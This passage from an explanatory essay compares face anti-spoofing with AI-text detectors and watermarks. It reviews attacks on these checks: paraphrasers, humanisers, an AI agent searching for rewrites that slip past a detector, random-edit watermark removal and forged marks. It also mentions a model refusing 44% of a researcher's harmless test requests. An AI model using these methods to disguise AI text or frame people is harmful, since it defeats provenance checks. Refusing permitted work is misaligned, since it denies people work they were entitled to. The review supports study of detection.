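Here L_new is the error on the new data, θᵢ is one of the network's adjustable numbers, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on θᵢ. In the ten-update test, this method nearly eliminated forgetting. Its AUC on earlier datasets fell by only 0.2 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the study's own method. But on two datasets that neither detector had trained on, its AUC was 78.4%, compared with 82.1% for the study's method. Protecting old knowledge too strictly seems to have left the network less able to learn features that also work on unfamiliar datasets.

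In *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) loosened the penalty by applying it only to the more important half of the numbers for each dataset. They also gave CLIP a small separate set of learned inputs for each dataset. In one test, they trained on prints from OULU-NPU and then on screen replays from SiW. Afterwards, the HTER on the prints was 14.2% with ordinary further training and 0.8% with their method. Both had an HTER below 0.2% on the replays. Forgetting therefore looks manageable, at least for prints and screens, once someone has supplied labelled examples of the new attack.

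### Five conditions for a lasting defence

These experiments and the earlier failures suggest five conditions. A defence can meet one of them and still fail because it doesn't meet another.

A defence works only while real faces and fakes differ in what it measures. Short-wave infrared detected such a difference for rigid masks, and adding it to colour cut the error on unseen attacks from 28% to 1%. The four sensors in WMCA did not detect one for disguise glasses. Differences in material probably last longer than differences in how attackers present the fake, such as a visible tablet edge, because an attacker can't easily give silicone the water content of skin.

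The defender must also control the measurement or hold a secret that the attacker can't learn in time. Face ID's built-in depth sensor largely forced Bkav to make a physical mask. By contrast, Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who sends a genuine picture of the account owner straight to the server, with nothing tying it to the current login. Three passive detectors accepted between 93% and 99% of these pictures.

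Attackers find it harder to improve a fake when they get little feedback. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding faint digital noise to pictures of prints and screens. With full access to a detector called SAFAS, the attacker raised its APCER (the share of attacks accepted) from 15% to 93% in one step. An attacker who could see only the detector's scores raised it to 23% after 1,000 queries. But noise prepared against SAFAS also raised the APCER of another detector, CDCN, from 11% to 72% without querying it. Hiding scores is therefore of limited use if the attacker can practise on a similar detector, or buy the same phone and test it at home. Research on adaptive attacks has repeatedly found that defences which looked strong against a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones designed to beat them.

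Defenders must find and label new attacks quickly. In the DeepSpeak tests, training on labelled examples of the newer deepfakes was enough to catch nearly all of them. Datasets for some attacks have come late. In the list compiled by Yu and colleagues for their survey of deep learning methods, the first dataset with makeup attacks dates from 2019, nine years after the first benchmark of printed photos. New methods keep appearing. *Ghost Attack* (2026) presents what its makers believe is the first dataset of attacks that use free-space optical projection instead of a print, screen or mask. An operator may not notice such an attack until the real customer complains, because a successful impostor looks like an ordinary customer.

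Finally, a defence's false alarms must be rare enough for users to tolerate. Paravision's system met this condition in RIVR, where it kept both error rates low. CPG-PAD would not meet it for cosmetic makeup attacks that it had not trained on. To miss only 1% of them, it would have to reject 22.6% of genuine faces, compared with 61.7% for the baseline. Few services could turn away that many customers, so most would have to relax the threshold and accept more attacks. Delay also matters. Xu and colleagues estimate that a passive check can take less than a second, while a movement challenge usually takes several.

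### A simple model of the race

The fourth condition depends on how quickly attacks change as well as on how quickly defenders respond. The following model is an original illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose a new attack that beats the current defence appears every T weeks, and the defence takes L weeks to catch up. The system is then exposed to at least one working attack for this fraction of the time:

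exposure = min(1, L/T)

| Situation | T (weeks) | L (weeks) | Exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow attacks, slow updates | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| Fast attacks, fast updates | 6 | 4 | 67% |

The second defender responds four times as fast but is exposed more than twice as much of the time, because new attacks arrive almost nine times as often. To get back to 31%, it would have to respond in under two weeks. If L is longer than T, the next attack arrives before the defence has dealt with the last one, so the system is always exposed.

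L includes the time needed to notice the attack, collect examples, retrain the detector, test it and deliver the update. Faster training helps little if noticing takes months. If the remedy is a new sensor, L may be as long as customers keep their phones. A detector that generalises well makes T longer, because it stops some new attacks immediately and those attacks don't count.

In the model, attacks arrive at regular intervals. If they arrived at random with the same average interval, some periods of exposure would overlap, and the fraction would be 1 − e^(−L/T), or 26% and 49% in the two examples. The model also counts every update as a complete success, although a retrained detector may still miss some of the new attacks or stop detecting old ones.

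The model's biggest omission is how much harm each attack does. The model counts a mask that takes days to make for one victim the same as a program that anyone can download, even though a bank might lose less in a year of exposure to the mask than in a week of exposure to the program.

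## What does this predict for detecting AI-written text?

If AI-text detectors behave like face anti-spoofing detectors, they should score very highly on text from the language models whose output they were trained on. They should do worse on text from new models and on text that someone has edited, then recover when their makers retrain them. False alarms should rise when human writers differ from those the developers had in mind, as they did in face checks when genuine users sat in dim light.

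The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags as AI. It corresponds to BPCER (the share of genuine attempts wrongly rejected) in face anti-spoofing, but a false positive usually does more harm in text detection. A wrongly rejected customer can take another selfie, but a student may have to answer a charge of cheating if a detector flags their essay.

### Detection from word probabilities

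A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word and then choosing one, usually a fairly likely one. People choose unlikely words more often. A likelihood-based detector therefore runs a text through a language model and measures how probable its words are, which requires no training on examples of AI text. The standard measure is perplexity (PPL):

log PPL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)

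N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ | earlier words) is the probability the model assigns to word i given the words before it. Suppose the words of a four-word sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/4, or about 3.2. This is roughly the perplexity if the model were choosing among three equally likely words each time. A low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text.

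Plain human prose can also have a low perplexity, so later methods compare the text with something. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares it with altered copies of itself:

1. A language model computes the log probability of the passage, log p(x).
2. A second model rewrites a few short stretches of the passage, and repeats this to make k slightly different versions.
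3. The first model computes the log probability of each version.
4. The detector subtracts the average for the versions from the value for the original:

d = log p(x) − (1/k) × Σ log p(x̃ⱼ)

AI text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, because the model that wrote it favoured probable words. Most changes make it less probable, so d is large. Changes to a human text have a less consistent effect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that such methods work best with access to the generating model, which teachers seldom have.

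Binoculars, a 2024 method, uses two language models instead. It divides the log perplexity of the text by the log cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are, on average, according to the other. The division corrects for unusual subjects. A story about an astrophysicist capybara has a high perplexity even if an AI wrote it, but the subject also makes the two models' predictions less certain, so both numbers rise and the ratio stays low.

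### Trained classifiers

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers typically build one as follows:

1. They collect human text from before 2022, when few people used language models.
2. They ask language models to write a counterpart to each text, on the same subject and of about the same length.
3. They train a neural network to tell the two groups apart.
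4. They run it on more human text, find the passages it wrongly flags, add similar examples to the training data and train it again.

The second step prevents a shortcut like the ones in face datasets, where a network could learn the marks of one laboratory's printer. If all the human texts were film reviews and all the AI texts were essays, the network could learn to tell reviews from essays. The fourth step, hard negative mining, reduces false positives. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes Pangram, a leading commercial detector, as a classifier of this kind. DetectGPT did so poorly on the company's own benchmark that *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) left it out of most comparisons.

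### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI released a free classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. According to *AI Correction* (2023), it flagged 26% of AI texts and 9% of human ones, so it was only about three times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one. The company withdrew it on 20 July because of its low accuracy, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The classifier missed most AI text from the day it came out, so better generators did not cause this failure. Some phones likewise accepted printed photos when they were new.

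The same year, Krishna and colleagues showed that DIPPER, a language model they trained to paraphrase whole paragraphs, could defeat several detectors. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that DIPPER's paraphrases significantly reduced the accuracy of DetectGPT, OpenAI's classifier and the commercial detector GPTZero. Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the maker of a language model stores everything the model writes, then searches the collection for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. This worked with 15 million stored texts, but the maker would have to store users' private conversations.

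Sadasivan and colleagues went further by paraphrasing each passage up to five times. The retrieval defence's accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%, and the AUC of likelihood-based detectors such as DetectGPT fell from 96.5% to 25.2%. At that AUC, the detectors usually scored human text as more likely to be AI-written than actual AI text, a reversal like the one some face detectors showed on new datasets. Paraphrasing did little harm to the text's quality. Human raters gave 89% of DIPPER's paraphrases high marks for grammar and about 70% high marks for preserving the content.

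Dugan and colleagues released the RAID benchmark in 2024 to test detectors on different generators, kinds of writing and ways of disguising AI text. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, say that detectors from that time were generally brittle, but that modern trained detectors generally score near the maximum on such benchmarks. For example, in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts drawn from RAID. RAID's AI texts came from older models, so the researchers generated new ones with three recent models, and both detectors caught them all.

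### Plain text from current models

The two most useful independent tests of commercial detectors cover several kinds of writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news, blogs and reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same detectors on 495 older passages by 99 authors and on new text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the new text came from a short, plain prompt, and some imitated a particular author's style.

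| Detector | 2025: human texts flagged (%) | 2025: AI texts missed, by model (%) | 2026: human texts flagged (%) | 2026: plain AI texts missed (%) | 2026: imitations missed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0 | 1.3–2.7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPTZero | 0.7 | 0.3–2.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 2.7–37.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 18 |

Pangram and GPTZero did very well on plain text in both years, although the language models had changed completely. Originality.ai missed far fewer AI texts in 2026 but flagged more human ones. Of its 19 false positives, 16 were fiction. A stricter threshold would have this effect, but the prompts and human passages also differed, so the two tests don't show which change was responsible.

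In the largest recent test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people. If future texts are like these, its false positive rate is probably below about 0.03%, far lower than the 1% false rejection rate at which NIST compared face algorithms. However, one of the researchers works at Pangram's maker, and the team excluded human texts whose origin they doubted and all texts in other languages.

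Desai and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models by simply asking them to judge who wrote each text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the AI texts, the same share as Pangram, and flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. Models have only recently become this accurate. On a smaller sample, accuracy at recognising AI prose was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (2026). Across 61 models, accuracy at recognising AI prose and ideas had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability.

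Many of the test texts were public, so the models might have seen them in training. But on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The advances that improve a language model's writing also seem to improve its ability to recognise AI writing. Little in the history of face anti-spoofing suggested this, since a better printer doesn't help a camera recognise prints.

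### A new model and a retrained detector

Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite abstracts of scientific papers, then tested the results on Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram was nearly perfect on older models, but it flagged only 34% of these abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written. Its performance improved significantly after an update in May. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, so the gap lasted around two months for this kind of text.

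Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at about the same time. Ren and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their texts differed in length, or because their prompt and data were unlike those Pangram was trained on. So a new generator can defeat a detector on one task while the detector still works on others, and a single overall score would hide this.

Ren and colleagues also trained their own small classifiers on single sentences, using text from one language model at a time. These nearly always exceeded 89% accuracy on text from that model, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences from another model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), the best classifiers had an AUC of at least 99.4% on familiar data, but they all did worse on new subjects and kinds of writing. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the methods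 that were most accurate on familiar data overfitted to it, while simpler linear methods generalised more consistently.

But newer text is not necessarily harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) plotted a detector's performance against generators' release dates and found that the detector did better on newer generators. The most plausible reason is that its training data contained plenty of text from models like GPT-4o but little from small, older ones. The performance of deepfake detectors also seemed to depend more on how familiar a generator was than on its age.

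The closest example of a detector left unchanged for years is a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained on text from GPT-2, its 2019 model. Sadasivan and colleagues found that the large version caught all the plain AI text in their test at a 1% false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas tested the smaller version on text from the 2025 models, where its AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. The two tests used different texts and different versions of the classifier, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how much its performance declined over time. The smaller version also flagged 95% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5. Newer generators can't explain those false positives, because the human passages dated from before 2020.

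### Edited and imitated text

Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through a commercial humaniser, a program that rewrites AI text to pass as human. Depending on the genre and language model, Pangram missed between 0% and 5% of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. GPTZero had been nearly as good as Pangram on the original text, so its score there did not predict this weakness.

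*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports the opposite result for Pangram, which, like GPTZero, caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts after humanisation. The two studies used different tools and kinds of text, so a detector's result against one humaniser is a poor guide to its result against another, as with masks in face anti-spoofing.

Retraining helps detectors catch rewritten AI text. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 humanisers and paraphrasers for Pangram Labs. Many existing detectors failed on the rewritten text, but the researchers trained one on such text that caught it while keeping false positives low. Pangram says that some of its internal models detect humanised text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

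Determined opponents can also adapt to the retrained detector. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent search for rewriting instructions that would get text past a fixed detector, and it succeeded against Pangram for most of the abstracts. They repeated the contest three times against their own classifier, retraining it after each round on everything the agent had used. Each new search took more attempts, but in the last round the classifier still missed about half of the rewritten text. The result of this true adaptive attack resembles those for face detectors.

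Their alternative, test-time adaptation, caught 99% in the last round. It uses the fact that many AI texts in a batch of submissions share the same habits, even if those habits are new. Training looks for a classifier f that solves

minimise P_U(f(x) = human), subject to P_H(f(x) = human) = 1

where H is a set of texts known to be human and U is the unlabelled batch. The classifier must accept every known human text, but as few of the new ones as possible. Human submissions resemble the known human texts, so they should pass, while a cluster of texts that resemble one another but not the human set should not. Using a whole batch is more practical for writing than for face checks, since a journal or university often receives hundreds of texts at once.

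Light editing raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether a detector should flag human writing that an AI has lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after an AI had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Neither flagged any of the originals. These flags are correct if the rule forbids all use of AI, but they are false positives if it allows help with grammar. Makeup causes a similar problem for face anti-spoofing systems.

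### Which human writers detectors flag

Likelihood-based detectors tend to flag people who write in common words and simple sentences, including many who learned English as a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on English-test essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written, while the detectors rarely flagged writing by native speakers.

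*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. The manuscripts discussed below date from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers count every AI flag on them as a false positive. Each manuscript also has a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The data came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers.

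| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged (%) | Edited manuscripts flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The log-rank detector, which measures how high each word ranks among a language model's predictions, flagged everything at its default threshold. Binoculars also uses word probabilities but flagged almost nothing, so the problem lies in particular detectors and thresholds. The human editors' corrections halved MAGE's false positives and increased Fast-DetectGPT's, even though the author and content stayed the same, so these detectors were responding partly to style.

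Park and colleagues did not test commercial products, and the evidence on those is thinner. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, says it found significantly more false positives for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, but only when counting just the plain verdict "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" and less confident verdicts. A university that treats every "mixed" verdict as evidence of cheating is therefore using a much less reliable test than the one advertised.

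Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues measured the effect of this by training a classifier on abstracts from 2010 and testing it on later ones. Its accuracy on human sentences fell from 86% for those written in 2010 to 73% for those written in 2020. Another widely used method, which estimates how much of a collection AI wrote, gave a figure of 15% for sentences from 2020, when the true share was close to zero.

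Developers can't easily correct for this drift, because text from 2026 may contain AI writing. They may have to pay people to write new examples and make sure that those writers don't use AI. Large training sets may delay the problem, since Pangram's estimate of AI use in recent abstracts was close to the estimate from Ren and colleagues' adaptive method.

### Is there a limit to detection?

The theoretical dispute concerns the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

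A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With TV = 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, it can catch no more than 11%. Sadasivan and colleagues apply this limit at every threshold and find the area under the resulting curve, which gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-generated text is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.595, only slightly better than guessing. "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" argues that better language models will imitate human text more closely, so TV will shrink and detection will become harder.

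Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but reply that a detector may have more than one sample. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read many posts. For n independent samples, they prove that the distance between the two distributions of whole collections is at least 1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2). A standard inequality gives the slightly stronger result

TVₙ ≥ 1 − exp(−n·TV²/2)

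If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 for each post, it is at least 0.39 for 100 posts and 0.993 for 1,000. The best detector's AUC is at least (1 + TVₙ)/2, where TVₙ is the distance for n posts, so it would be at least 0.70 for 100 posts and 0.997 for 1,000.

In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two. If the passages were independent evidence and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, two passages would give about 81%, so some of the gain may come from how the pairs were built.

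The argument depends on independence, and the sentences of one essay share a subject, a style and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, in which the required number of sentences includes an extra term:

(1/TV) × Σ (cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of sentences in group j, such as those on one topic, and ρⱼ measures how strongly they depend on one another. If the whole essay is one group, this term grows as fast as the essay does. If the dependence is also strong enough, the theorem guarantees nothing, however long the essay is.

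A thousand posts from one account aren't fully independent either. If a person's natural style resembles a chatbot's, every post will share that resemblance, and more posts will only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. A single essay is even harder to classify. Even if its 40 sentences were independent, with TV = 0.1 the inequality would guarantee a distance of only 0.18.

These examples assume a very small TV, but the accuracy of current detectors implies that it is often large. Ren and colleagues note that balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on human and AI text, can't exceed (1 + TV)/2. Their sentence classifiers nearly always exceeded 89% on familiar models, so TV for a single sentence was usually at least about 0.78. Pangram's 98% on whole abstracts implies a TV of at least 0.96. The bound is correct, but it barely limits detection of this kind of plain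 AI text.

Sadasivan and colleagues based their expectation partly on GPT-2, whose larger versions came closer to human text on a simplified measure. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, while modern chatbots are also trained to follow instructions and give helpful answers. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram often labeled text from models without this extra training as human. Much of the difference between chatbot text and human text therefore seems to come from the extra training, and it could shrink if makers trained chatbots differently.

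### Why text differs from faces

Text offers defenders fewer lasting advantages than faces do. A phone maker can add a depth sensor, but a finished essay is only a string of characters, with no equivalent of skin's water content or a pulse. Of the five conditions for a lasting defence, control over the measurement is therefore the hardest to meet, unless the generator adds a watermark. Some services record the writing process instead. One Pangram tool replays a document's history and shows whether someone pasted in a large part of it. This resembles checking how a video reached the system as well as its content, but a person can still retype AI text.

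Attackers also get plenty of feedback, because anyone can submit a text to a public detector, edit it and try again. And human writing changes more than live faces do, because people edit AI drafts and pick up phrases from the AI text they read.

Even so, commercial detectors have done better on plain text than the record of face anti-spoofing would suggest. Face detectors with nearly perfect scores on familiar data often had error rates of 10% or more on new datasets, while the best text detectors have kept false positive rates near zero across essays, news, fiction and scientific writing. This is probably partly because a developer can get thousands of labelled texts from a new language model within days of its release, whereas making one mask takes days. The two-month gap after GPT-5.4 suggests that the rest of the process of updating a detector takes longer.

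Text detectors also usually face weaker opponents. Every presentation attack is meant to fool a system, but most chatbot users aren't trying to fool a detector. The makers of the large chatbots also have little obvious reason to train them to pass as human, although Ren and colleagues report that some smaller groups fine-tune models to do so. The low miss rates on plain text therefore mostly apply to people who don't try to hide their use of AI. For people who do, the prediction from face anti-spoofing has held up well. Results vary greatly with the method of disguise, and retraining a detector against one method doesn't reliably stop the next.

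## What does this predict for watermarks?

The detectors described so far look for unintended differences, such as printing dots, a missing pulse or a chatbot's habits of phrasing. A watermark is a difference that the defender adds deliberately. The company that runs a generator hides a statistical signal in its output and keeps the secret key for recognising it.

A watermark is added deliberately, so fixing a generator's flaws doesn't remove it, and a new model can carry one from release. The defender also holds a secret, as some of the longer-lasting face defences did. If face anti-spoofing is a guide, new generators should weaken watermarks much less than they weaken other detectors. Watermarks are likely to fail when attackers damage the signal, copy it onto something else, or use a generator that doesn't add one.

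### The green-list scheme

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The best-known watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, changes the scores before the conversion:

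1. A program turns the previous token into a number, using a function that the company can keep secret.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. The model chooses the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It recreates the green list for each position in the text and counts how many tokens are green. A writer who doesn't know the lists will hit them only by chance, so the detector computes

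z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 140 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 100, so z = (140 − 100)/√50 = 5.66. With a threshold of 4, an unmarked text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of triggering an alarm.

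Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on 200-token texts from a small language model, with δ set to 2. The texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, where the model had little choice about the next word. After "Barack", for example, "Obama" is so likely that a small bonus for other words makes no difference.

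The low false alarm rate is a major advantage over the detectors in the previous section. Someone who writes in simple English should use words from the green lists about as often as a novelist does, so there is no obvious reason the test would flag people who learned the language late more often than others. Repetition can cause false alarms, because a phrase that happens to be green counts each time it appears, but the detector can avoid this by counting each phrase only once. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a million human essays would still produce about 30 false alarms.

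### What editing does to the signal

If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens at random, the 100 that remain include about 70 green ones, and about 50 of the replacements are green by chance. The expected green count is then 120, which gives a z of 2.83, too low for an alarm. An 800-token text with the same share of replacements would still have a z of 5.66, because the signal grows in proportion to the length while the random variation grows only with its square root.

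This calculation is too favourable to the defender. Each green list depends on the previous token, so replacing one token also changes the list for the next token. Only a quarter of the positions keep both their own token and the one before it, and the rest are green about half the time.

| Text | Tokens | Expected green | z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 200 | 140 | 5.66 |
| Half replaced, simple calculation | 200 | 120 | 2.83 |
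| Half replaced, simple calculation | 800 | 480 | 5.66 |
| Half replaced, lists change too | 200 | 110 | 1.41 |
| Half replaced, lists change too | 800 | 440 | 2.83 |

Under the more realistic calculation, the text would need about 1,600 tokens to reach a z of 4. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also covers versions that make the green list depend on several previous tokens. With a window of four tokens, the same random replacement would leave only one position in 32 intact. But people rarely change every other word. They tend to rewrite some sentences and leave others alone, and the untouched stretches keep their signal.

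### Tournament sampling in Gemini and Claude

Google uses a different scheme, SynthID-Text, to watermark text from its Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token through a knockout tournament:

1. A program combines the last four tokens with the secret key to get a random seed.
2. The seed determines several scoring functions, each of which gives every token a random score of 0 or 1.
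3. The program draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random, and in each pair the one with the higher score under the first function wins. A coin toss settles ties.
5. The winners meet in new pairs under the second function, and so on until one token is left.

Three rounds need eight candidates. The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would need over a billion candidates, but a program can calculate the winner's probabilities without drawing them all.

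A one-round example shows why this need not distort the text. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast". Two random candidates are both "grey" a quarter of the time, both "overcast" a quarter of the time, and mixed half the time. If the function scores "grey" higher, "grey" wins every mixed pair and has a 75% chance overall. If it scores "overcast" higher, the chance is 25%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%. These cases balance out over many seeds, so "grey" still appears half the time. The detector, which has the seed for each position, averages the scores of the chosen tokens. That average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

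Google tested the watermark's effect on quality by using it in live Gemini conversations and collecting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on nearly 20 million responses. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. This is good evidence that readers don't mind the watermark, but the test didn't measure how well the watermark survives editing.

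Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a version of the same method. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark is sparser in factual passages and code, where often only one word is right. Light editing probably won't remove it completely, but replacing every word will.

Better generators could still weaken watermarks indirectly. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, and that training on human feedback can reduce variety further. This leaves fewer choices in which to hide a signal, so the detector would need longer texts.

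### Can an outsider check for the mark?

Keeping the key secret makes the watermark harder to attack but also harder to verify. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm Claude's watermark using only prompts and replies. In the test, the model writes a given number and then chooses one of four words, such as fruit names. A watermark ties the choice to the preceding tokens, so changing the digits should shift the model's preference consistently.

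An existing version of the test worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, it found nothing in any of ten initial set-ups. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the words before it have already occurred. If SynthID-Text also counts words in the prompt, asking the model to copy a number turns off the watermark exactly where the test measures it. Desyatirikov demonstrated this on the small model but doesn't know whether Claude works this way.

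A redesigned test had more success. Fable's probability of choosing the preferred word varied by 0.57 between numbers, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two older Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some numbers than for others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. The probability also varied by 0.59 for an unmarked model from another company in a similar test. The official result was therefore inconclusive.

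By 8 November 2026, Anthropic also listed the two older models as marked. When Desyatirikov tested them again, one now showed a shift as large as Fable's, without any refusals. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation. But a careful researcher needed thousands of replies to find this evidence, so most people will have to rely on the company's own detector.

### Is removal always possible?

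A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without seriously damaging the output. A weak one survives only particular kinds of change. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two premises hold.

The attacker must be able to judge how well a text answers the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and that the attacker could ask the watermarked model to grade the text.

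The attacker also needs a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A long series of these changes must reach a wide range of good answers without getting stuck near the original, a property called mixing. A much weaker model can suggest the changes.

The proof then uses the fact that any useful watermark must have few false alarms, so marked texts can make up only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who makes random changes for long enough, rejecting any that lower the quality, will therefore probably end up with an unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme. The final text may have a different meaning from the original, but that doesn't matter to someone who just wants an essay that gets the same grade.

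If a prompt has only one good answer, an attacker can't reword that answer without making it worse. The model can't watermark it either, because watermarking requires a choice between words.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant of it, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third method. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly higher than the successfully altered texts, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

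Both premises can be partly true, and in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested how far they hold in practice. To test mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models identified the right origin in all 4,555 tests, though the hardest cases needed stronger models. If the text had been fully mixed, they could only have guessed.

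This doesn't settle whether the attack works, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin. The other experiments are more informative. Compared with human opinions, the best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 77.4%. The attacks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average, but only 10.5% after people checked that the text was still as good.

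The theorem is about an attacker with a reliable judge and enough time, so these results don't refute it. They show that the attack was unreliable in 2025 with the models the researchers used. The researchers tested three watermarks, none of which was SynthID-Text. Better models should make better judges, so the success rate may well have risen since. Zhang and colleagues expected their premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

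The theorem also matters less than it may seem, because it concerns attackers whose own models are weaker than the watermarked one. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that someone with an equally good unmarked model could ignore the marked text and generate new text.

### Forged marks

Removing a watermark lets AI output pass as human. Forging one makes a human text or a genuine photo look AI-generated, so a forger could frame a student for cheating or make authentic footage of a crime look fake. In face anti-spoofing terms, removal raises the APCER and forgery raises the BPCER.

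The crudest method is to edit genuine output. Suppose a chatbot writes a harmless 200-token reply with 140 green tokens, and someone changes five tokens to turn it into an insult. Even if each change removes two green tokens, 130 remain and z is 4.24. The detector would correctly attribute most of the text to the chatbot, but a reader might blame the chatbot for the insult. A watermark that resists removal by small edits will also survive small malicious edits.

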